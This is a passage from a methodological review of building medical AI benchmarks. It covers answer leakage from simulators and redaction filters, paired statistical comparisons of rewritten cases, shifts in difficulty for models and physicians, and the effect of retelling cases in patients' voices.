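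### Simulators leaked less than the case text

Builders of interactive benchmarks have worried more about leaks from the simulator. When the model being evaluated orders a test that the real patient never had, the simulator has to invent the result, often with access to the diagnosis. SDBench, for example, gives its "gatekeeper" model the full case file, including the diagnosis. The invented results might then fit the diagnosis too well.

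Zhu and colleagues tested this with five simulators. Some were ordinary language models prompted to produce laboratory results, and others were models trained on hospital records to do so. The simulators received the discharge history with the diagnosis, the history without it, or only the patient's sex and complaint. The researchers then tested whether a classifier trained on real laboratory results could identify the diagnosis from the simulated ones.

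Telling a simulator the diagnosis made its results at most 1.4 points easier to classify, and simulated results were always less informative than real ones. None of the team's five preregistered tests found leakage into laboratory results. The discharge history had a small effect, but the line naming the diagnosis added almost nothing to it.

The more striking problem was lost information. The team measured it as signal retention:

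retention = (p_sim − c) / (p_real − c)

Here p_sim and p_real are the average probabilities that the classifier assigns to the true diagnosis when it reads simulated and real results, respectively, and c is the probability from guessing, 1/50 or 0.02. If p_real is 0.20 and p_sim is 0.08, retention is (0.08 − 0.02)/(0.20 − 0.02), or 33%. The trained simulators retained 70% to 84% of the signal, and the instructed ones 16% to 62%, depending on the model and the type of classifier. An instructed simulator may therefore make a case harder.

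Simulated test results can also make a case easier. Real patients often have a normal result where their disease usually causes an abnormal one. A 32-billion-parameter simulator given the full file replaced 61% of these unexpected normal results with the textbook abnormality, compared with 39% when given only the patient's sex and complaint. In 175 cases from diagnosis groups that laboratory tests usually settle, an agent listed the right diagnosis among its top five 8.0 percentage points more often with this simulator's results than with the real ones. A few textbook values may help an agent that looks for decisive results, even if the full set of results carries less information. The team chose this subset after the main test, and the interval runs from 2.3 to 13.7 points, so the finding needs repeating.

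The main agent test was largely inconclusive. The agent scored 20.7% with real laboratory results and 19.6% with none, so a leak in those results would hardly have changed its score. The audit also covered only laboratory values. A simulator that writes X-ray or biopsy reports in free text could leak the answer in many more ways.

### What a name filter can and can't catch

The most common defence is a filter that searches the case for the name of the diagnosis, but filters differ in strictness. DiagGym's filter rejects a summary only if the diagnosis appears directly. The prompt in *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026) separates three levels: the exact name, a synonym or abbreviation such as "MI" for a heart attack, and an uncertain mention such as "rule out X". It explicitly doesn't count symptoms or laboratory patterns that only suggest a diagnosis.

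Stricter bans on disease names don't prevent the other kinds of leak. *Beyond English benchmarks* (2026), which describes a Brazilian Portuguese benchmark, forbids the rewriter from naming a disease in any form, including "suggestive of X" and "history of X". But its case template has a field for biopsy results, which often settle the diagnosis. The redaction prompt in *STAGE-Med* (2026) removes every disease name but keeps all findings and procedures.

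Strict filters can also remove too much. Banning "history of X" hides long-standing illnesses that any doctor would know about when the patient arrived, which makes the case harder than real practice. A builder should remove the diagnosis being tested and keep the conditions the patient already knew they had, unless one of those is the diagnosis being tested.

How the filter removes a name also matters. Many builders put a visible marker in its place, as in "admitted with worsening [REMOVED]". When Zhu and colleagues did this, their word-counting classifier got better:

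| Treatment of diagnosis words | Summaries | Discharge histories |
|---|---|---|
| Left in | 49.1% | 55.9% |
| Replaced with a marker | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| Deleted | 49.5% | 55.8% |

The likely reason is that the markers show how often and where the writer named the disease, which differs between diseases. The markers barely affected the language models in the study, but a model trained on such texts could learn to use them. Deleting the words is safer. *STAGE-Med* allows either deletion or a neutral phrase such as "a procedure on the liver", but such a phrase could cause the same problem as a marker, and it also names the organ.

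One of the audit's registered tests nearly hid its main result. The test compared the average probability that two classifiers gave the true diagnosis, one reading summaries and the other only complaints. The averages were almost identical (0.192 and 0.190), although the first classifier was right in 49.1% of cases and the second in 35.7%, because the first was less confident in its answers. Accuracy, or a score that corrects for differences in confidence, is a better way to compare classifiers when looking for leaks.

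### Could anyone have known this yet?

To catch confirmatory results and treatments that leak the answer, one can check when the information in a case became available. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) developed such a check for *OpenTumorBoard*, a benchmark of 611 cancer cases from recorded meetings in which specialists decide on a patient's treatment. The tested model has to reach the decision itself, so the case must not contain anything that followed from it. A model checks whether anyone could have known each statement at the decision point.

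If the specialists decided to operate, the case text has to leave out the surgeon's findings during the operation, later scans and the patient's survival. It also has to leave out any statement that a drug "was initiated", because that reveals the decision, unless the treatment clearly began before the specialists met. Earlier treatments and their results stay in the text.

After a first attempt in which the model tended to rewrite whole sections, Li and colleagues allowed it only to delete text from the case. Under this rule, no edit added a new content word to a case. For questions about the case, the model can keep the wording, trim it, paraphrase it or drop the question, in that order of preference. It drops a question if only later events could reveal the answer.

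Then comes a second reading of every edit, which sorts the edits into five classes:

1. a pure deletion
2. a restatement of recorded facts in new words
3. a negative finding that the record never states
4. a new fact without support
5. a fact that now contradicts the record

The last three need repair. The second reading also covers a random sample of unedited items to estimate how many faults the first pass missed. Items that someone already considered suspicious are counted separately because they would distort that estimate. Finally, a cross-check compares the parts of each case with one another. This is worth copying because the most common faults were inconsistencies within a case, such as a fact that the model had cut from one question but left in another.

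Models made all of these judgments. Three doctors reviewed a sample of 15 cases, but they rated whether the summaries were complete and accurate, and a complete and accurate summary can still reveal the answer.

Li and colleagues keep statements that have no clear date, but Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) delay them in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, an audit that replays hospital stays day by day. Their model splits each record into events, supports each with an exact quotation and notes the day the information became available. If that day is uncertain, the tested model gets the information on the latest plausible day. The tested model never sees the doctors' own assessments, plans or diagnoses. Delaying undated facts may make a case too hard, but for a benchmark meant to show that a model is good enough for patients, that is a safer error than making the case too easy by keeping them.

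Events are harder to date in case reports, because authors don't always describe them in order. For *DiagTrace* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 510 case reports, two people checked the complete sequence of events in two articles and found problems with the order in both. Cutting a report just before it reveals the diagnosis, as CUPCase and MedCaseReasoning did, can therefore leave in results that came later, or remove a symptom that the patient had from the start.

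*VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) combines several of these checks on 188 lung cases. Each case has three stages, and the tested model gets results only for the tests it orders. Before the first stage, a model checks whether the opening text states the confirmed diagnosis, and the software deletes the phrase if it does. This step catches only the named diagnosis, but the people who built the cases had already reviewed each stage for retrospective statements and for confirmatory evidence not yet available at that stage, and had revised or excluded the cases that leaked.

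For the man with the painful toe, a decision-point test set at arrival removes the crystals, the negative test for bacteria and the diagnosis. It keeps his age, the swelling, the water pill and the pain that woke him at 3 a.m., because he could have reported all of that at the front desk. If the doctor wrote down the hour only because it fits gout, a check based on when information became available can't detect that. HINDAUDIT's summaries show the same limit, since the gap remained even though their instructions restricted them to the time before arrival.

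The best remedy for selected details is a source written before the diagnosis was known, such as a triage record or an admission note. Where none exists, Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing next to every score a baseline score based on the information available when the patient arrived. A builder working from case reports can approximate this by also testing each model on just the patient's age, sex and main complaint. If a model scores 80% on the full cases and 75% on those three facts, the benchmark barely tests how it uses the rest of the text. If it scores only 20% on the three facts, the builder should find out which sentences make the difference and who could have known that information at the time.

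## Measuring whether rewriting made the cases easier or harder

A rewritten case can keep every fact of its source without leaking the answer and still be easier or harder to answer. Clearer wording alone may change the difficulty. Measuring the change requires a paired comparison, in which the same model answers both versions of every case and the benchmark's builder counts the answers that differ.

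### The paired comparison step by step

Evaluators can measure the change in difficulty by running one model on all the source cases and then on all the rewritten ones, in separate conversations. They need to keep the model version, prompt, sampling settings, order of the answer options and scoring rule the same, because a change in any of them can shift scores as much as rewriting does. In *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of rewritten maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.1% on 1,319 school maths questions in a side experiment and 93.9% on the same questions in the main evaluation.

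The builder next sorts the pairs by whether the model answered each of the two cases correctly. For example, with 400 pairs, a model might correctly answer 280 source cases (70.0%) and 316 rewritten cases (79.0%).

| | Rewritten case right | Rewritten case wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source case right | 258 | 22 | 280 |
| Source case wrong | 58 | 62 | 120 |
| Total | 316 | 84 | 400 |

The 320 cases with the same result both times don't affect the difference in accuracy. It depends on the 58 that went from wrong to right (b) and the 22 that went from right to wrong (c), out of n pairs:

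- Change in accuracy = (b − c) ÷ n = 36 ÷ 400 = 9.0 points
- Standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n = √76.76 ÷ 400 = 2.19 points
- 95% interval = 9.0 ± 1.96 × 2.19, or about 4.7 to 13.3 points

If the builder had treated the two runs as tests on unrelated sets of cases, the interval would have been wider, about 3.0 to 15.0 points.

The usual significance test is one that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. If rewriting had no overall effect on difficulty, about 40 of the 80 changed answers should have gone each way. McNemar's statistic measures how far the real split is from an even one:

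(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = 36² ÷ 80 = 16.2

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of at least 16.2 less than once in 10,000 times. The rewritten cases are almost certainly easier for this model. The result may differ for other models, so the builder should repeat the test with several, including some unrelated to the rewriter.

Showing that rewriting barely changed difficulty takes many paired cases. If a fifth of the answers change, the margin of error is about 12 points with 50 pairs, 4.4 points with 400 and 3 points with 850. A non-significant result from 50 pairs is therefore not evidence that the two versions are equally hard. These margins also assume independent items, so a benchmark with several questions per patient needs an interval calculated over patients rather than questions.

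The models' scores on the source cases should leave room to rise or fall. A model that gets 96% of the source cases right can improve on only 4% of them, which would hide most of the effect of an easier rewrite.

### Cases that drop out along the way

Filters complicate the comparison because the cases they discard are rarely a random sample. *RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a rewritten maths problem only if proof-checking software verifies its answer. The system kept 92.2% of the problems at the easiest level of MATH, a set of competition-style questions, but only 33.7% at the hardest. A medical filter that removes cases whose diagnosis is hard to infer, as MedCaseReasoning's did, probably also removes more difficult cases than easy ones.

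The builder should therefore test the discarded source cases too. Suppose the 400 pairs were left after filtering 600 source cases, and the model got 64% of all 600 right. The finished benchmark is 15 points easier than its source material. Filtering accounts for 6 of those points (from 64% to 70%) and rewriting for the other 9 (from 70% to 79%).

Choosing source cases by their scores causes another error. Suppose a model has an even chance of getting each of 100 cases right, and the builder rewrites only the 50 it got wrong. On a second attempt, the model would get about 25 of those right even if the wording hadn't changed, so the rewriting would seem to have raised accuracy from 0% to 50%. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The builder can correct for it by running the selected source cases again and comparing the rewritten versions with that second run.

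### Equal averages and reshuffled rankings

An unchanged average can hide large changes in individual cases. If 40 answers had gone from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong, accuracy would have stayed the same and McNemar's statistic would have been 0, even though a fifth of the answers had changed. If the heart cases had become easier and the skin cases harder, comparing a model's results by specialty would be misleading.

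Some answers change after rewriting just by chance, because models can answer the same question differently on different runs. Running the source cases twice shows how often this happens. If 30 of 400 answers change between two runs on identical text and 80 change after rewriting, chance probably explains fewer than half of those 80 changes.

An average over many models can also hide differences in how rewriting affects each one. Cheng and colleagues had a model rewrite GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, into 871 variants. The mean accuracy of 16 models rose only from 79.3% to 79.4%, but Kimi K2 Thinking gained 3.5 points and MiniMax M2 lost 2.3.

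Rankings need a separate check, because a change in the average score doesn't show whether the models changed order. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of paraphrasing, used a small OpenAI model to reword each question from six general benchmarks five times. The scores of 34 models fell significantly, while their rankings stayed relatively stable. But the models' average scores on the original questions ranged from 24% to 87%, and six models did no better than guessing. Rewording would have to change scores a great deal to reorder models that far apart.

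Models with nearly equal scores change places more easily. Cheng and colleagues also rewrote 30 problems from AIME 2024, an American maths competition, with different numbers and wording. Mean accuracy fell from 84.5% to 70.3%, perhaps because the models had seen the originals, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.81. GLM-4.6 dropped from a tie for fourth place to twelfth, but only 3.6 points separated those places on the new versions. MiniMax M2 lost 29 points, twice the average loss, which is better evidence that a model's standing really changed.

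For someone choosing between two models, the most useful number is the change in the gap between their scores, reported with its own confidence interval. If model A leads model B by 6 points on the source cases but trails by 1 on the rewritten ones, the gap has changed by 7 points, and the interval shows whether chance could explain that change.

### Are generated and rewritten items easier?

The best evidence comes from outside medicine, and much of it suggests that rewriting makes test items easier. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) used GPT-4-Turbo to recreate two reading tests that people had written. CondaQA tests whether a reader understands what a negated statement implies, and DROP requires counting, comparing or calculating with facts from a passage.

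All five models did better on the generated DROP questions. GPT-4-Turbo's score, which measures how well the words of its answer match the correct one, rose from 59.3 to 81.8, and the other four models gained 17 to 24 points. On CondaQA, the gains in accuracy ranged from 0.4 to 14.3 points, and GPT-4o moved from last place to first. Llama 3.3 was the clearest exception to the general rise in scores, falling from first (51.2%) to last (36.4%) on a stricter measure that requires the right answer for all four versions of a passage.

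Expert review would not have revealed the problem, because sixteen language-processing researchers and doctoral students judged 65% of a sample of generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58% of the human-written ones. Gill and colleagues think the generated material followed the instructions more closely because it was simpler. The human writers had interpreted the instructions in slightly different ways, and their CondaQA questions tended to be much longer.

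The generated questions were new, not rewrites of the old ones, so this was not a paired comparison. The team dropped generated questions on which fewer than two of three annotators agreed, which may have removed some difficult ones. The CondaQA samples were small, so the changes in ranking are less certain than the large gains on DROP.

*Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2026) used a model to rewrite questions so that they were less ambiguous. The rewriter received each question, its correct answer and a background text from which another model had removed the answer. Across 19 models and a range of question sets, accuracy rose by an average of 13.0 percentage points. On chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard expert-level test, GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 13.9% to 37.2%.

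One original question is "What kind of lasers are crystals of zinc sulfide used in?" The rewriter, which already had the answer, changed this to ask which part of the electromagnetic spectrum such lasers usually operate in. The new wording is clearer, since "what kind" could refer to the laser's size, use or design, but it also indicates to the model what sort of answer to give.

To keep rewriting from giving models extra help, Majurski and Matuszek had a judge model rate how much each version gave away, and they discarded any rewrite that scored worse than its original. They describe the remaining set as strictly more difficult by the judge's ratings, yet the tested models did much better on it than on the originals, so a judge's ratings evidently can't replace testing the models directly.

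They attribute the improvement to rewriting the question in a separate step, because the improvement disappeared when the tested models had to rewrite each question themselves before answering. But the separate rewriter had seen the correct answer, and the tested models presumably had not, so the improvement could also come from hints about the answer that the rewriter left in the questions. A better control would use a separate rewriter that doesn't know the answer.

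The gains were also less consistent on newer question sets. Every model improved on every set published before its knowledge cutoff, but some did worse on later sets. The later sets required more reasoning, so the study can't separate the effect of their age from that of their content.

Rewriting can also make a test easier by removing faulty items. Cheng and colleagues looked for these by counting the questions that two strong models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both got wrong. On GSM8K, the school maths test mentioned above, both models missed 28 of the 1,319 original questions (2.12%) but only 10 of the rewritten ones (0.76%). The drop is unlikely to be chance, since McNemar's statistic would be 8.5 if none of the 10 were rewrites of the 28 missed originals, and 18 if all of them were.

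The count is only a rough measure of quality, because two models can both miss a sound but hard question and because each model answered each question only once. If the improvement comes from repairs, it is more likely due to clearer wording than to corrected answers, because the system accepted a new version only if its program reproduced the original answer from the original numbers.

### Why longer or stranger wording is a poor guide

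Zhou and colleagues tested whether the change in difficulty can be predicted from the text alone, using rewritten MATH problems and 13 small open models. For each problem, they scored a model +1 if it solved only the original, −1 if it solved only the rewrite and 0 if the result was the same. They then averaged the scores over the models and correlated that average with features of the text.

| Feature | Correlation with the drop |
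|---|---|
| Change in the problem's length | 0.00 |
| Difference in wording | −0.03 |
| Change in the size of the numbers | 0.01 |
| Change in the length of the solution | 0.10 |
| Length of the formal proof | 0.14 |
| Length of the new solution | 0.17 |

How different a rewrite looks is therefore almost unrelated to how its difficulty changes. Longer solutions go with slightly larger drops, but even the strongest correlation (0.17) explains only about 3% of the variation in rank. These are averages over small models, so effects that differ between models may have cancelled out, but a large effect of length or wording on all the models would still have shown up.

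After rewriting, Qwen2-1.5B scored 21.1 points lower on the easiest problems, while other models improved at some difficulty levels. Zhou and colleagues read problems that had become easier and found that the algebra was often no simpler but the question was clearer. In one original, two quadratic expressions "differ only in their constant term". The solver needs to infer from this that their coefficients for x² and x are identical, which is stated directly in the rewrite.

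The studies don't support a fixed correction, such as taking 13 points off every score on a rewritten benchmark. Lunardi and colleagues found that plain paraphrases lowered scores, while Majurski and Matuszek found that rewrites aimed at clarity raised them. Projects differ in the instructions they give the rewriter, its access to the answer and the quality of the original cases, so each builder has to measure the effect on their own benchmark.

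### Making items hard on purpose

Generated items can be difficult. *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau, 2025) introduces CHASE, a method that turns a simple problem with a known answer into a harder one. For maths, a model extends a word problem one step at a time, and each new step uses the previous answer without stating it. For example, if the answer to the first problem is that Jack has 4 pens, the next step might say only that Jill has three times as many as Jack has now. Other models check each step separately, which is easier than checking the whole chain.

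The best of 15 models, all now old, scored 65.4% on the maths problems, 63.2% on questions about long documents and about 38% on programming tasks. When Patel and colleagues simply asked a model for challenging problems, three leading models scored 73% to 89% on them. Those problems were also worse, with errors in 34 of 100 maths problems.

Part of CHASE's difficulty comes from selection. The team discarded roughly three-quarters of the maths problems that GPT-4o mini had solved, and smaller shares in the other two sets. Problems made by simply asking a model for them went through the same kind of filter and remained easy, so the step-by-step construction must have contributed something. But a set selected using one model's failures will look harder for that model than for others, and some of the model's failures will be due to chance or faulty questions.

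Asking a model to make items harder can make them easier. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-5 write harder versions of problems from four sources. On 14 AIME problems that most models could already solve, mean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 68.7%. On AMO-Bench, a set chosen because strong models struggled with it, accuracy rose from 31.8% to 44.6%. Across the four sources, the new accuracy roughly followed 30 + 0.47 × the old accuracy, so sources with an original accuracy above about 57% became harder and those below became easier. Four points are too few to establish a rule, but the likely reasons would apply in medicine too. Rewrites of very hard problems regress towards average difficulty, and a pipeline that keeps only items whose answers it can confirm will reject many of the hardest new ones.

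Items that look difficult also contain more mistakes. When a judge model picked the hardest of up to five new versions of each AMO-Bench problem, experts accepted 54.0% of its choices on first inspection, against 63.5% of the unselected versions. Selecting items for difficulty without checking the answers will therefore add errors to a benchmark.

A more controlled approach is to rewrite cases to a chosen difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes BenchFill, which finds gaps in a benchmark's range of difficulty and has a model rewrite existing items towards a target between 0 and 10. If a medical benchmark has many easy and many very hard cases but few in between, this could add cases of medium difficulty, as long as the builder measures how hard the new cases are instead of assuming they match their targets.

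### Which changes are repairs and which are faults

A 9-point rise may mean that the benchmark has improved, become worse, or both. We can use the case of the man with the painful toe to sort the possible causes.

| Cause | Example | Usual effect | Repair or fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity removed | "What is going on here?" becomes "What is the most likely diagnosis?" | Easier | Repair, unless the benchmark is meant to test how models handle vague requests |
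| Noise removed | The rewriter drops an old knee injury and a cousin's diabetes | Easier | Acceptable in a test of knowledge, a fault in a test of practice |
| Source error corrected | The answer key said "pseudogout", and the rewriter's check led to a correction | Easier | Repair |
| Facts lost | "No bacteria" disappears from the joint-fluid result | Usually harder | Fault |
| Cues added | The man now drinks beer most evenings | Easier | Fault |
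| New error | The crystals become rhomboid, which suggests pseudogout, but the answer is still "gout" | Harder | Fault |

Irrelevant text can make a question much harder. When Patel and colleagues added irrelevant documents to their questions, the accuracy of all four models they tested fell steadily as the text grew longer. Hospital records are full of irrelevant detail, so a rewriter that removes it also removes part of the task a model would face in use.

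Errors introduced by rewriting can also make a benchmark seem much harder than it is. Zhou and colleagues compared three earlier methods for rewriting maths problems and found that only 80% to 87% of the new MATH items had a correct reference answer. At 80%, a perfect model could lose up to 20 points because of wrong reference answers.

Added cues are the hardest to judge because the same sentence can clarify a question and give away its answer, as the zinc sulfide example shows. A reasonable test is whether someone who didn't know the answer could have made the same edit.

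The builder can separate repairs from faults by adding a third version of each case, in which a physician corrects clear errors and ambiguities in the source and changes nothing else. If the model gets 70% on the sources, 74% on the corrected sources and 79% on the rewritten cases, repairs account for 4 of the 9 points gained, and the other 5 need another explanation.

To find out why the model's answers changed, a physician can read the original and rewritten versions of each affected case side by side and mark what differs. The invented example has only 80 such cases, few enough to check this way. If an added detail looks responsible, the builder can remove only that detail and run the case several more times. If the model then goes back to its old answer, the detail probably caused the change.

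It also helps to read some of the cases where the model's answer stayed the same after rewriting. If rewriting adds a cue to a case the model could already solve, the model's score won't change, but the cue would still help a weaker model.

### Physicians may find different cases difficult

The evidence above concerns difficulty for models. No published study appears to have given physicians both the source cases and their rewritten versions and compared the results case by case.

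The closest evidence comes from exams with newly written questions. In *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* (Law, So and colleagues, 2025), 24 interns and residents in Hong Kong answered 100 questions written by ChatGPT-4o in a mock exam and, three weeks later, 100 written by human experts in the real exam. On average, they got 78% of the generated questions and 69% of the human ones right, a difference of 9 points (95% interval 3 to 15). The doctors had more time to prepare for the real exam and more reason to try hard, so the true difference in difficulty may be larger.

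The type of question is one likely cause. Reviewers classed 84 of the generated questions as tests of remembering or understanding, compared with 56 of the human ones. They also found six generated questions with logical cues in the text and six whose correct answer repeated a word from the text. They found neither flaw in the human questions. Both sets were revised before the exams, so these cues may not explain the final scores.

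Other exam studies had mixed results. *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* also found generated questions significantly easier for test takers. In *Quality assurance and validity of AI-generated single best answer questions*, students correctly answered 70% of the generated questions and 64% of the human-written ones, a difference that could be due to chance. *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology* found almost no difference (79% and 81%), but it used only 15 generated and 14 human-written questions, so it could have missed a large difference.

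Generated questions can also be as hard as human-written ones on average but worse at separating strong students from weak ones. In *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, 159 medical students took a test containing both kinds. The discrimination index, which measures how much better strong students do on a question than weak ones, averaged 0.19 for the generated questions and 0.29 for the human-written ones. Three generated questions had a negative index, meaning weaker students did better on them.

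Results from models can't stand in for results from doctors. LiveClin's generated questions were much harder than physicians' questions for three older models, whereas the Hong Kong doctors found generated questions easier. The two studies used different questions and rewriters, so they don't contradict each other, but they show why a builder should not assume that difficulty shifts in the same direction for models and doctors.

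Asking models to estimate difficulty for people helps only a little. In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026), twelve models rated how hard exam questions would be for the intended test takers, on a scale from 0 to 100. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) found that such ratings matched real difficulty less well than models' judgments of which of two items would be harder. A benchmark builder could have a model compare each source case with its rewritten version, in both orders, to decide which pairs physicians should examine first.

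Some benchmark builders test clinicians, but not on both the source cases and the rewritten ones. Four clinicians answered 100 questions for *Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels* (2025), and their accuracy fell as the intended level of difficulty rose. That supports the order of the levels but can't show whether rewriting made all of them easier or harder. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) plots the average physician score against the average model score for each of 60 cases. Making that plot for both the source and rewritten cases would show whether a case's scores moved in the same direction for physicians and models.

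A paired test with physicians needs a different design, because people remember a case they have just read. One solution is to split the physicians into two groups. The first group reads the odd-numbered cases in their source version and the even-numbered cases in their rewritten version, and the second group does the opposite. No physician reads the same case twice, and both groups contribute equally to the results for each version.

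With 40 physicians and 100 cases, each version of each case would get 20 answers, for a total of 4,000. At around 70% accuracy, the change for a single case would have a margin of error of about 28 points, too wide to be of much use. The average change over all 100 cases would have a margin of about 3 points at best, and somewhat more if rewriting affects some cases much more than others. That is precise enough to detect a shift as large as the 9 points in the invented example.

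## What happens when the voice or format of a case changes

A paraphrase keeps the narrator and layout of a case. Many benchmarks instead let the patient tell the story, or make the tested model ask for the facts one at a time. Accuracy usually falls after either change, but the new voice or format may not cause the whole drop.

### Three voices for the same patient

To measure the effect of voice, Singh and colleagues retold each of 1,000 MedQA questions in three ways. The first is a clinician's third-person account. In the socioeconomic voice, the patient talks about symptoms alongside worries over money and work. In the cultural voice, the patient talks about family and tradition and describes symptoms in metaphors. Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters answered all 3,000 versions.

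The models' mean accuracy was 63.5% in the clinical voice, 54.6% in the socioeconomic patient voice and 53.1% in the cultural patient voice. The error rate rose from 36.5% in the clinical voice to an average of 46.2% in the two patient voices, or about a quarter more wrong answers. Every model did worse in both patient voices. Larger models were more accurate overall, but the gap between voices was no smaller for them. That may not hold for frontier models, which are far larger than any in the study.

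One case describes a 53-year-old shopkeeper with eight months of irritability, muddled accounts and trouble finding words, but no hallucinations. The correct answer is Pick's disease, a form of frontotemporal dementia, and 8 of 11 models chose it when given the clinical version. In the cultural-voice version, he says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and only 2 models answered correctly, while 8 chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes visual hallucinations.

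Singh and colleagues think the models mistook the metaphor for a symptom. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models' answers split the same way on the socioeconomic version, where the patient says plainly that he isn't seeing things and the full original question follows his account.

### What else changed along with the voice

The patients' versions differ from the clinical ones in more than voice. They average 261 and 301 words, compared with 117 for the clinical versions, and only about half give the patient's age as a number. Most also contain invented details that could affect the diagnosis or treatment. Singh and colleagues tested whether these differences explain the gap by measuring it again on subsets of the questions.

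| Possible cause | Questions compared | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| None excluded | All 1,000 | 9.6 |
| Length | Shorter half of the retellings | 9.4 |
| Length | Longer half of the retellings | 9.8 |
| Missing age | 299 where both patient versions give a numeric age | 8.5 |
| Added details | 344 with at most one relevant addition per patient version | 9.4 |
| Missing age and added details | 106 that meet both conditions | 6.5 |
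| Lost facts | 84 where the original question follows the socioeconomic version | 6.8 |

The missing ages explain a little of the gap, and the other factors seem to explain even less. But the tests for length and added details are both limited. Nearly all the patients' versions are long, so comparing the longer half with the shorter half can't show how models would do on a patient's account of 117 words. By the strictest of the three model judges, only 8 of the 1,000 questions had no relevant addition in either patient version, which is too few to test separately.

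In the last row, the models had every sentence of the original question and still did worse, which is the best evidence that lost facts aren't the main cause. However, the rewriter had appended the original text to these 84 questions by mistake, so they aren't a random sample.

Singh and colleagues also acknowledge a confound that none of these tests removes. Their rewriter produced the clinical versions at a temperature of 0.25 and the patients' versions at 0.90. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, so the patients' versions may be harder to follow for reasons unrelated to who is speaking. The study lacks a neutral paraphrase written at 0.90 and matched to the patients' versions in length, which would control for this. The team therefore describes the result only as sensitivity to these particular retellings, which is fair.

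The paper, including its appendices, doesn't give the models' accuracy on the original MedQA questions. All three voices are rewrites, so the 9.6-point difference is between rewrites and doesn't show how far accuracy fell from the originals. An accuracy of 60% on the originals would mean that the clinical rewrite made the questions easier and that the patients' voices lowered accuracy by only about 6 points. An accuracy of 67% would mean that all three rewrites made the questions harder.

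To isolate the effect of voice, a benchmark builder needs four versions of each case: the source, a clinical paraphrase, the patient's account, and a neutral paraphrase with the same length and temperature as the patient's account. Comparing the source with the clinical paraphrase gives the effect of rewriting. Comparing the patient's account with the neutral paraphrase comes much closer to the effect of voice.

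Smaller edits avoid some of these problems because they leave most of the text unchanged. In *The Medium Is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina and colleagues changed non-clinical features of patient messages. According to Singh and colleagues' summary, typos, colourful language and gender cues all altered models' advice on how urgently the patient needed care. A changed recommendation isn't always wrong. A patient's sex can matter medically, and when two levels of urgency are both defensible, switching between them is inconsistent but not necessarily an error. Benchmark builders need reference answers to tell whether such edits also make models less accurate.

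### Turning the patient's account back into a vignette

Singh and colleagues then tried the reverse, having each model rewrite the patient's account as a clinical vignette and answer from that vignette alone. One medical model, Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B, rarely produced a usable vignette, so the averages cover the other 11.

| Method | Clinical voice | Patients' voices | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
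| Answer directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Ignore the patient's way of speaking | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| Reason step by step and ignore it | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Rewrite as a vignette, then answer | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |
| Extract facts into fixed fields, then answer | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |

Rewriting halved the gap, mostly by raising accuracy on the patients' versions. Part of the improvement occurred because the second step also gave the models the original question sentence, which many of the patients' versions had reworded. On the 207 questions where both patient versions already contained that sentence, rewriting narrowed the gap by 3.3 points, compared with 5.6 points on the rest.

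Sorting the facts into fixed fields narrowed the gap just as much, but only because accuracy fell further in the clinical voice than in the patients' voices. The fields left out some facts, such as exposures and home remedies. Because a gap between voices can shrink when accuracy falls, builders should report the accuracy for each voice alongside the gap.

The vignettes also contained invented facts. Of those based on patients' accounts, 34% gave a numerical age that was not in the account, and these ages were off by a median of 8 years. An invented vital sign, laboratory value or drug dose appeared in 29% of the vignettes from the socioeconomic voice and 19% of those from the cultural voice. The rate of invention ranged from 5% of vignettes for Gemma 3 12B to 39% for Ministral 8B. About 12% of the invented values matched the original MedQA question, so the models may sometimes have been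 recalling the exam case.

In a sample audited by a judge model, each relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 1 point, so the additions don't explain the gain from rewriting. Lost facts seem to explain most of the remaining gap. The vignettes kept 96% of the facts from the clinical versions but only 84% and 81% from the two patient voices. Adjusting for this difference eliminated the remaining gap in the sample.

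Given these results, any benchmark that turns real patients' messages into tidy vignettes will probably be easier for models than the original messages, even if the vignettes leave out some of the patient's facts. Some vignettes will also give an age that nobody stated. As a simple safeguard, software could flag any number in a vignette that doesn't appear in the patient's message, although it would need to recognize ages and doses written out in words.

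### A thousand journal cases as text and as conversation

In a conversation, the tested model also has to find the facts. CRAFT-MD (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), an early test of this, compared models' diagnoses from written vignettes with their diagnoses after questioning a simulated patient about the same cases. *MTDiag* cites it as evidence that accuracy drops substantially when models have to draw out the information themselves. The models it tested are now old, but newer benchmarks use the same design with more cases.

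*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison. The team used 1,000 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) published between 1992 and 2026, leaving out patients who couldn't speak for themselves. They split each report into the final diagnosis, a script of what the patient could have told a doctor, and a register of all examination and test results, including the published images.

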